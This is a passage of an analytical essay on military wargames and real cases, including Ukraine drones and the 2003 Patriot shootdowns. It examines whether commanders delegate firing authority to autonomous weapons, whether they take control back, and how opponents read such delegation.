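RAND's 2020 experiment with ground vehicles comes closer to directly comparing weapons with and without a communications link. Tarraf and colleagues had participants play a baseline game and then a game with AI. The rules of the second game included countermeasures such as jamming.

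Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. Jamming is an obvious possible cause, although RAND's summary does not single it out. The result suggests that a commander might want to delegate because a vehicle that waits for instructions may lose a fight that an autonomous one would survive. But the researchers had to write the rules for vehicles that did not yet exist, so the size of the advantage depends on their assumptions.

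RAND's summary does not describe players switching a vehicle from remote to autonomous operation. If players could not choose whether a vehicle was autonomous, the experiment measured performance, as Aquatic Tiger did, rather than willingness to delegate. Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait, which again suggests that they were willing to lose the vehicles, but not necessarily that they trusted the vehicles to choose targets.

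The players' conversations were more relevant to delegation. Both sides discussed what the remote and autonomous systems could and could not do, and changed how they used them accordingly. They also identified limitations that engineers would need to reduce before commanders were likely to accept a system. This implies that commanders would not necessarily accept an autonomous vehicle even if it performed better. If the players had written an order for each vehicle before sending it out, covering what it should do if it lost contact, the experiment could have shown how far they themselves accepted the systems.

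### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Real operators in the war in Ukraine face the same choice. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio links, so an operator may lose contact with an attack drone shortly before it hits. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the operator can steer them until impact.

Another answer is software that finishes the attack. The operator marks a vehicle on the drone's video feed, and the software keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it even if the radio link fails. The operator still holds engagement authority, because the software only guides the drone to the vehicle the operator chose.

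The operator gives up the chance to cancel the attack. If a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from the target, it takes another 30 seconds to arrive. In that time, soldiers might climb out of the targeted vehicle and surrender. The software might also lose the vehicle behind a tree and lock on to a different one. The machine would then in effect have selected a target, though no one meant to delegate that decision.

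A drone that flies to an area and chooses a target there has engagement authority from the start. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seems to have involved such a drone, although it is unclear whether jamming had anything to do with it. Grouping these drones with those that only finish an approved attack would exaggerate how much authority has passed to machines because of jamming.

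The same mistake could affect a game. If players could choose only between a drone that needs a working link and one that selects its own targets, some might choose the second just to let the drone finish an attack a person had already approved. An analyst would then count them as willing to delegate the choice of target.

Letting software finish an approved attack works only if a person can see the target before the link fails, so it is also of limited use for the weapons in Aquatic Tiger. An operator in Ukraine can often see the target, because the drone may be seconds from impact when the signal is lost. An underwater drone that has travelled more than 1,000 kilometres without contact may meet its first target long after anyone could have selected it. Its commander therefore has to let it choose a target, find a way to restore contact, or leave it unarmed.

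## Do players take control back after delegating it?

None of the games described so far is known to have recorded a player taking control back from a machine. A game could show whether players do so when a machine makes mistakes or the crisis changes, but only if their links to the machine still work. A commander who has lost contact with an uncrewed boat, for example, cannot take back control of it. The closest evidence comes from a real war in 2003, when American commanders twice restricted what the Patriot missile system could do by itself, each time after it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

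### What a game would have to record

A game can show whether players take back control only if some of them delegate it and later get a real chance to reverse that decision, and if somebody records who did so and why.

In the Hoover session described in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, every group kept a human in the loop throughout, so the session provides no evidence on whether players take back control after letting a machine fire. Teams that delegate may trust machines more or fear the attackers more than teams that don't, and either could affect whether they change their minds.

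The reason for a reversal matters because a player can take back control without changing their mind about the machine. The captain in the strait might take back control of the gun because it sank a fishing boat and the captain now thinks differently of it, or only because the attackers had left.

A team may leave the machine in charge because its original reason for delegating still applies, for example if ten boats are still approaching. A team is reluctant to take control back if it keeps a setting it would not choose afresh. To detect reluctance, an analyst needs to compare teams that have already delegated with teams making a fresh choice in the same situation.

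Suppose 20 teams start with the gun firing by itself and 20 start with a human in the loop, and all 40 then face the same attack. If 12 teams in each group end up with the gun firing by itself, the starting setting made no difference. If 18 of the first group keep automatic firing and only 10 of the second group switch to it, the starting setting probably mattered (p ≈ 0.01, Fisher's exact test). The designer would have to assign the starting setting at random, perhaps telling teams that the previous captain had left it that way. If teams chose their own, the first group would consist of teams that already liked the machine. But teams that inherit a setting have no pride in having chosen it, so this design could miss one reason teams are reluctant to change it.

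Only teams that delegate can take control back, so the useful sample may be small if players choose whether to delegate. For example, if 10 of 48 teams delegate and 3 of those take control back, the observed rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent.

### How the existing games measure up

*Human vs. Machine* reports that all 48 teams in the Stanford game learn that the AI system did not perform as intended. This gives them a strong reason to take control back, but the scripted second move has no option to change the weapon's setting.

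Teams also describe their response in their own words, so some may have asked the president to switch the system off, but the paper reports no such requests. If the plans do contain any, an analyst would have to exclude teams that had opposed auto-fire from the start, because they would be objecting to the president's decision, not reversing their own.

| Game | Had players delegated to a machine? | Could they reverse it? | Reversals reported |
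|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 48 teams | Some may have; no published count | Only by writing it into their plan | None |
| Hoover session in Washington, number of groups not given | No | They had nothing to reverse | None |
| George Mason, one human team | No; the game had no AI weapon | The team could reverse its other orders | None involving a machine |
| RAND's Asia game, one game | Yes, for ships' missile defences | Probably | None in the public summaries |
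| Nuclear command game, 115 teams | Unclear; some delegated to people | 97 teams wrote a second plan | No published count |

In the nuclear game, a team that predelegated launch authority in the first scenario could have withdrawn it in the second. But if the team's second plan did not mention predelegation, an analyst could not tell whether the team had withdrawn the authority or assumed it was still in force.

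The George Mason game shows that players can change course when a game has several turns. Jaffer and Jones report that the human team shifted its attention from immediate provocations to strategic concerns as play went on.

RAND's game about Asia is the most likely to show whether players take control back. RAND reports that players put their systems on "different autonomous settings" during the conflict, which could include settings that gave humans more control, but the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account mentions only that players loosened human control over the missile defences.

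Another Hoover exercise was set in a South China Sea crisis about six years in the future. Breaking Defense (2024) describes large American and Chinese forces of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft, many of them run either by remote control or by AI. This setup is promising, but the exercise would meet the standard only if players could switch a drone from AI to remote control during play and somebody recorded when they did.

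Debriefs and officers' theses may describe a team taking control back, even if no published report does, since a facilitator who saw it happen would probably have written it down. For now, it is a hypothesis that players are reluctant to take control back.

### Why players might hesitate

A captain may worry that the ship will be exposed during the switch. Suppose its missile defences need 20 seconds to change from on the loop to in the loop, and cannot fire during that time. In the earlier example, the ship had only 24 seconds to fire after detecting a missile. If it detected one just as the switch began, the crew would have four seconds left to fire. A sensible captain would wait for a quiet moment to switch, but there might not be one.

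A captain who worries that the defences will be too slow under human control has the same reason to keep the machine in charge as to delegate in the first place. Only the danger of the changeover itself makes taking control back harder than not delegating at all.

After the machine has handled the boats for an hour, the captain may also not know which ones it has already classified as harmless or why it fired on another. A captain who took over then would be making decisions with a poorer understanding of the situation than before delegating.

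Early success could also make the captain trust the machine too much, because a run of correct assessments may feel much more convincing than it should. Suppose the captain thinks the system is equally likely to be 95 or 99 percent accurate, and it gets its first ten assessments right. If the assessments are independent, a 99 percent system would do that about 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent system about 60 percent of the time. The captain should therefore raise the probability that the system is the more accurate one from 50 percent to only about 60 percent.

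Finally, the captain may fear looking weak. If a team gave its weapons more autonomy to show resolve, as RAND's players did, reducing that autonomy could look like withdrawing the threat. Jaffer and Jones offer some support for this fear. The people playing China backed down against an assertive human team, but against a more cautious team run by a language model, they attacked two groups of Taiwanese-held islands to prepare for an invasion. However, each team played only one game, neither changed a weapon's autonomy, and the China players were Americans who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions.

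A designer could separate these causes by changing one feature of the game at a time.

| Possible cause | What to vary between teams | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure during the switch | Whether the change is instant or leaves the ship briefly defenceless | More teams take control back when the change is instant |
| Lost awareness | Whether teams get a summary of what the machine has seen and done | More teams take control back with the summary |
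| Trust from early success | Whether the machine's first few engagements go well or include a near miss | Fewer teams take control back after early success, even with the same stated accuracy |
| Fear of looking weak | Whether the opponent can see the setting | More teams take control back when the change is secret |

The summary would need careful design, because revealing that the machine had nearly hit a fishing boat could reduce players' trust in it as well as restore their awareness. Asking players for their reasons would help, but they may be more willing to admit fearing a gap in the defences than fearing embarrassment.

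The results might also understate how reluctant real commanders would be to change a setting, because the bias towards action noted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* would encourage players to change it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

RAND suggests that past attacks by autonomous systems on friendly or civilian targets may help explain failures of more advanced ones. The most useful case for studying how people take control back is the Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes it in detail. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years.

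In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is at most on the loop. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more kinds of aircraft and missile that can be mistaken for one another, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

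When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to take part directly. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. In his account, the Army came home proud of the system, became complacent and relied on automatic mode more than it should have. He described the dangers in a 1992 paper and argued for caution, without success.

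In late March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Both crew members died. Commanders then ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking targets but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before firing.

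This was a partial attempt to take control back. A person now controlled when the launchers could fire but did not approve each target, so once a launcher was ready, the machine again had engagement authority. Commanders could have required approval for each shot by using semi-automatic mode, but that would have weakened the defence against ballistic missiles.

The arrangement failed in early April. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements at battalion level, ordered units to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the units below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and with no missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing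 "Fratricide"* (2005) identifies the airman killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley counts the two shootdowns among only 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. This returned the decision to a person, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get authorisation, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. This drawback never became apparent because no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

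The two decisions are evidence against any strong claim that commanders are unwilling to give up automation. Commanders tightened control within about two weeks of the first shootdown and again when the first restriction failed, but both times people had already died. Before 2003, near misses and a written warning had not led to tighter control, which is consistent with the idea that early success builds too much trust.

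### Was trust really to blame?

The Army's inquiries give some support to the trust explanation. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. At his request, an Army Research Laboratory team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and operate.

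A separate Army board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. It also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this recommendation was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley's view deserves weight because he knows the system so well, but the Army had ignored his warnings, which may have influenced his view. He also worked on the laboratory's review, so the review does not independently confirm his account.

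*Machine Failing* (2024) proposes that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contribute to accidents, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four supporting cases. Another is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

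The two explanations overlap, since Hawley also criticises Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode, but they lead to different expectations about taking control back. If excessive trust was the main problem, a more sceptical tactical director might have saved the F-18. But making a launcher ready also allowed the machine to fire, so even a sceptical director could have given the same order if design was the main problem.

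Restoring human control would not have removed all danger of friendly fire. MIT Technology Review reports a third incident in the same war, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar unit.

### Experiments on resuming control

Psychologists use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for the difficulty people have in taking over when automation fails. A person is out of the loop in this sense when they have stopped following events closely, even if they are officially on the loop and able to intervene.

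In one experiment, software automated part of a navigation task and then failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept while the software was working strongly affected how much of that understanding they lost. Watching a machine seems more passive than doing the task, so people take in less.

This suggests giving the person part of the job throughout. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied settings between full human control and full computer control in a task whose conditions kept changing. Such settings have improved performance in simulations, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. In the strait, the captain could let the machine track every boat but require the officer to classify some, so that the officer would already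 know the situation if the captain took back control of the gun.

Hawley is less hopeful about people whose only job is to supervise. Vane had described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at staying alert for that long and then need time to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly. They also lose skill when the machine does most of the work. Simulators can help, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they most need to step in.

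These findings support the idea that lost awareness makes taking over difficult, but they do not show that people avoid taking over. In the navigation experiment, participants had to resume control because the software failed. A captain whose gun is still working has a choice, and might not realise how much awareness they have lost. They could then take control back too readily and make poor decisions.

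Even a well-informed operator can be wrong to take over. Hawley notes that operators who distrust automation may supervise it too closely during an attack by many ballistic missiles and become overwhelmed. Players who often take control back in a game are therefore not necessarily showing good judgement.

### Operators and policymakers

An operator at a console decides what to do about a particular track, often within seconds, whereas players in the Stanford game discuss and then recommend a rule for the coming week. The players are more like the Air Force commanders who withdrew Patriot's authority than the crew who might have aborted the missile.

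Lost awareness probably affects operators and players differently. An operator's attention fades over hours of watching a screen, but players usually get a briefing at the start of each turn on what the machine did and what went wrong. The briefing may restore the awareness they would otherwise lose by delegating, so a turn-based game could make taking control back look easier than it is. A designer could reduce this problem by making players ask for information and spend time reading it.

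Players also do not feel the danger of taking control back unless an umpire imposes it. The Air Force accepted a serious gap in the defences, but it did so when Iraqi missile attacks happened to be over. If the rules treat the change as immediate, a player who tightens a setting at the end of a turn may face no gap.

Trust and the fear of looking weak seem more likely to affect both roles. An operator can become complacent after many correct engagements, and so can an official who reads reports of them. An operator mostly answers to superiors, but a player in the role of a senior official may also worry about allies and the opponent. The tactical director's experience suggests that the prospect of blame can encourage people to intervene, since the board wanted to reprimand him for failing to stop a missile. But an official might also expect blame for switching off a defence if a successful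 attack came just afterwards.

A game could have one player set the policy and another operate the weapon under it. This would show whether an order to take control back works as intended. If a game about policy had recorded the order to put the Patriot launchers on standby, an analyst would probably have counted it as taking control back, although the machine still selected the target when it shot down the F-18.

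## Do players foresee how an opponent will read their delegation?

The captain in the strait may let the gun fire by itself to survive an encounter with ten boats, but whoever commands the boats may see only that an American warship has just freed its weapons. None of the games described so far appears to have included a comparison between how players expected an opponent to read such a change and how the opponent said they read it. Surveys about automated threats and a small set of games in which experienced players faced a rival with AI provide evidence on parts of the question.

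### Error, notice and alarm

A player who thinks ahead about delegation may have any of three dangers in mind.

| What the player foresees | Example in the strait | What might reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The machine may err | The gun sinks a fishing boat | More testing, or tighter limits on targets |
| The opponent may notice the new setting | The boats' commander overhears an order or sees the gun react faster | Secrecy, unless the captain wants to deter the boats |
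| The opponent may take it as preparation for attack | The commander decides to strike before the ship does | Explaining the change, or moving the ship away |

A player can foresee that a machine will make errors without foreseeing how an opponent will interpret the decision to use it. The teams in the Stanford game heard how accurate the AI system was, so they had a reason to think about its errors. The groups in the Washington session who insisted on a human in the loop may simply have distrusted the machine. Neither result shows that players considered how the other side would interpret auto-fire, although the Stanford teams had instructions to avoid escalating the crisis.

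RAND's players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, so they presumably expected China to notice. Two of the plans quoted from the nuclear command game also included telling the opponent about predelegation. In both cases the players seem to have hoped the opponent would respond with caution. But a player who correctly expects the opponent to notice can still misjudge what the opponent will conclude.

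An opponent's alarm may be reasonable. A ship about to attack would expect return fire, so it would have good reason to put its defences on automatic first. Suppose the boats' commander thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the ship is about to attack, and that ships preparing to attack free their guns 80 percent of the time, while ships that only fear an attack do so 20 percent of the time. On learning that the gun is free, the commander should raise the estimate to about 17 percent. If ships that only fear an attack free their guns 60 percent of the time instead, the estimate should rise only to about 7 percent.

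The automatic setting is therefore most alarming when it is unusual. If a navy often switched its defences to automatic in exercises, doing so in a crisis would cause less alarm, but it would also be a weaker way to show resolve.

### An automated blockade of Cuba

The case for delegating openly is that it can make a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, explain this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Delegation could similarly commit a government to a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. A leader might back down at the last moment, but a machine doesn't take the consequences of firing into account unless programmed to.

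Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, has also studied AI and the Cuban missile crisis. *Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ruhl, 2022) cites his research, which uses the example of an automated American blockade. In October 1962 the US Navy formed a line of ships around Cuba to stop Soviet weapons deliveries. With people in charge of the ships, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could send a freighter towards the line and bet that President Kennedy would not order an attack that might lead to nuclear war.

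If uncrewed American ships were set to fire on any vessel that crossed the line, and nobody could call them off in time, Kennedy's nerve would no longer matter. Only Khrushchev could prevent the shooting, by ordering the freighter to stop.

This works only if Khrushchev knows about the arrangement and believes it, so secret delegation can't deter in this way. It also works best with the human out of the loop. Keeping an officer on the loop who can stop the ships from firing makes delegation safer, but it weakens the threat because Khrushchev could bet that the officer would stop them.

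In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) works through a similar blockade without the Cuban setting. A defender's autonomous ships will attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance, and an enemy's crewed ships are approaching. Sacks argues that the outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the enemy that they do.

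| | The enemy is convinced | The enemy is not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Both sides know what will happen at the line; the most stable case | The enemy has to guess, and may cross a line that is real |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | The defender is bluffing, which works until the enemy finds out | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks therefore favours testing such weapons where a rival can watch. Armed forces usually prefer to hide what their weapons can do, but he points out that this secrecy also makes it hard for a rival to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That confusion is the most likely to make delegation look like preparation for attack.

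### Why an opponent might not believe it

A rival can't easily check whether a weapon is set to fire on its own. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". For example, an operator of the Navy's Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun, can "flip on the algorithm" when too many missiles are coming in, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The gun would look much the same from another ship either way. Its reaction speed might reveal the setting, but only once it had started shooting.

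A leader can also change the setting in secret. Kennedy could have announced an automated blockade in the morning and restored human approval by the evening. Throwing the steering wheel out of the car convinces the other driver because he can see that it is gone and can't be put back. Software is easier to reverse unseen, and even if an inspector confirmed the ships' settings, the crew could change them the next day.

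Leaders also have good reasons to keep control. Horowitz argues that they generally avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and that armed forces prefer full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones. At the Cuban quarantine line, a human commander could let a tanker through after learning that it carried only oil, while an automated ship might fire on it anyway. An opponent who knows this has reason to suspect that leaders have kept control.

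These objections are strong against using delegation as a deliberate threat, but they give much less reason to think delegation is harmless. Khrushchev must find the threat fairly believable to be deterred by it, whereas a suspicion may be enough to alarm an opponent. A rival who knows that settings can be changed in secret may suspect the worst whatever the captain announces.

### How people read an automated nuclear threat

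Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument on the people who would receive such a threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. British respondents first read a vague warning, then a version in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

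The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated group, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent in the other group. A second study of about 1,060 people removed the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. A third put both versions to 117 members of Parliament. All three gave some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent.

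Survey respondents did not face the hardest practical problem, knowing whether the system was on, because they were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about this could make the threat less effective. In the surveys' scenario, Putin also announced exactly what would trigger a launch. When a captain quietly lets a machine control a gun, the boats' commander has to guess both that the gun is automated and what will make it fire.

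In the first study, respondents did not see Russia as significantly more threatening when its threat was automated than when Putin was in charge. This is mildly reassuring, but in the scenario Russia had just invaded a NATO member, which may have left little room for their alarm to grow.

Members of the public also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the members of Parliament did not. The parliamentary sample was small, so a modest effect may have gone undetected. If the difference is real, a player who predicts an opponent's reaction by imagining an ordinary citizen could misjudge how officials would react.

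The studies measure how respondents read the threat. None of the respondents played Putin or predicted how Britain would react, so the studies don't show whether the person making the threat would have foreseen that reading.

### CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* games

The games that CSIS ran in early 2023 show in more detail how experienced national security professionals reason about a rival's reactions. The 29 players made decisions for Green State, an invented country that had a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Orange was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

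CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. Everyone read the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, which were to deter Purple and limit the risk of a wider war. The groups differed only in their intelligence about Purple's AI. One knew how capable it was, while the other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it had built them into its decision-making. Purple followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did, though they didn't know this.

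| Round | Purple's move | What players chose | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a crisis with Orange | Three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options | None significant in the mix or strength of responses |
| 2 | Strikes an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's military network to hit | None significant in the targets |
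| 3 | Strikes bases, satellites and warning radars, and threatens to use nuclear weapons | Another military response | Players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities hit back significantly harder, but without nuclear weapons |

Players also rated how likely their military responses were to lead to nuclear escalation, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups in the second or third round.

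The first round shows a possible difference between players who knew about Purple's AI and those who didn't. CSIS graded each option from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The informed players picked the mildest grade 10 times, compared with 4 times for the uninformed players, who picked grade 3 more often (23 times compared with 14). CSIS attributes this to the informed players expecting Purple's AI to detect even weak signals, and the uninformed players probing to see what Purple could do. Each player made three choices and the overall difference was not significant, so a larger game is needed to confirm the pattern.

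In their discussions, players in the informed group wanted to send more surveillance to the region, but recognised that Purple's automated warning systems might be unable to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They expected direct messages between the governments to reduce that risk. Players in the other group worried that Purple would feel pressure to deploy its own forces once it spotted the extra surveillance. They sent it anyway, and tried to offset the effect by seeking mediation and moving some ships and aircraft away from Purple.

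Experienced people can therefore foresee that a rival will misread a precaution, and may still decide to take it. However, they expected Purple to misread surveillance, and no one in the games had to predict how Purple would react if Green let its weapons fire by themselves.

The games tested how players respond to what they know of a rival's capability, which can be unrelated to how much the rival delegates. A country with AI throughout its forces may still require a person to approve each shot, while another may set a gun from the 1980s to fire automatically. CSIS does not report telling either group that Purple had given a machine authority to fire. Because no person was playing Purple, CSIS also could not check whether the players' fears about surveillance were right.

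The games have limits even as a test of capability. CSIS describes the known capabilities as balanced with Green's, so parity may have reassured the informed group as well as the knowledge itself. Players discussed their choices together, so their answers were not independent. The third-round difference is also one significant result among several comparisons. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States.

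### What it costs to ignore the opponent's reaction

How much foresight matters depends on how strongly the opponent reacts. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance of a missile strike that would do 100 units of damage. Autonomous defences would stop more missiles and reduce the damage to 70. The expected damage is 10 without delegation (0.10 × 100) and 7 with it (0.10 × 70), so delegation looks clearly better.

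This assumes that the chance of a strike stays at 10 percent. If delegation changes it to *q*, the expected loss from delegating becomes 70*q*. Delegating is then the better choice only if 70*q* is less than 10, so *q* must be below one in seven, or about 14.3 percent, which is about 4.3 percentage points above the original chance. A player who ignores the rise compares 7 with 10 and always delegates, however alarmed the opponent is.

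A smaller rise in the chance of a strike cancels the benefit of delegating when a strike was unlikely to begin with. With the same losses, the break-even rise is always 43 percent of the original chance. That is almost 13 percentage points if the original chance was 30 percent, but less than one point if it was 2 percent. Delegating early, before anyone has attacked, gives a crew time to prepare, but it is also when an opponent's misreading can most easily cancel the benefit.

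A player can consider separately whether the opponent will notice the new setting and whether it will alarm them. For example, the opponent might have an even chance of noticing it, and might then see it as either a defence or preparation for attack.

| What the opponent does | Probability | Chance of a strike in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | 50% | 10% | 5.0 points |
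| Notices and sees a stronger defence | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Notices and sees preparation for attack | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **14.5%** |

The expected loss is now 10.15, slightly worse than not delegating. If the probability of the alarmed reading were 15 percent instead of 20, with the difference going to the defensive reading, the chance of a strike would fall to 12.75 percent and the expected loss to about 8.9, making delegation the better choice again. A player who misjudges the probability of the alarmed reading by five percentage points can therefore make the wrong decision.

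With these numbers, hiding the setting would be better still, because the expected loss stays at 7 if the opponent never notices. But the government would give up any deterrent effect and would have to be confident that the setting would stay secret.

The example leaves out the machine's own mistakes. If these add an expected loss of 1, the break-even rise drops from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The example also leaves out the possibility that the opponent will delegate too. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that some kinds of automation may help when one side adopts them but do harm when both do. An opponent who responds by delegating its own firing decisions adds a second machine that could fire by mistake, even if the opponent never intends to strike.

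### Strategic stability: arguments from 2025 and 2026

Recent writing on strategic stability (roughly, the absence of pressure to strike first) is divided over whether AI will make such reactions more common. Horowitz finds reasonable arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. Fear of losing a fast war could push governments towards predelegation, or towards launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. But faster analysis of warning data could give leaders more time to think, and their wish for control should make them careful.

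He expects a country that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. If so, an insecure country seems to have more reason both to automate and to fear a rival's automation. A player facing such a country should probably expect it to read the player's delegation with more alarm than the player's own government would.

The surveys in Horowitz's work with Schwartz suggest that automating a threat can help a government get its way, which would tempt leaders to do it, but this essay stresses that leaders dislike giving up control. Both can be true if the advantage is real but most leaders don't think it is worth the loss of control. An opponent would then have to judge whether it was facing one of the exceptions.

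AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Even if that is right, the danger of a misread setting largely remains, because humans alone could decide to strike first. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces the collection containing Horowitz's essay, likewise warns that new technologies can threaten stability by affecting decision-makers' psychology in a crisis.

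Horowitz suggests, as one remedy, an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Navies could then learn what each other's settings normally mean, and be less likely to mistake an automatic defence for a prelude to attack. The agreement could also help after a mistake, because governments have difficulty showing that a software error really was an error. But Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and the captain in the strait is changing the setting during a crisis.

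### Comparing a prediction with the opponent's account

People played the opponent in both RAND's game about Asia and the George Mason game, so researchers could have asked each side how it thought the other would interpret its delegation. To do this well, the team that changed a setting would write down how likely the opponent was to notice and what the opponent would conclude. Before hearing anything from that team, the opponent would list the changes it had noticed and say what it thought they were for, because asking directly about the setting would give the change away.

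Asking teams to predict how an opponent will read their delegation could change what they choose, as a fixed menu can. Researchers could ask half the teams for predictions during play and the other half only at the end. If the teams asked during play delegated less, that would suggest players don't usually think about how the opponent will read their delegation unless reminded.

Players might predict an opponent's reading more accurately in a game than they would in a real crisis. Players who share a language and many of the same assumptions, like the Americans on both sides of the George Mason game, are likely to read each other more accurately than an American captain and a Chinese commander would.
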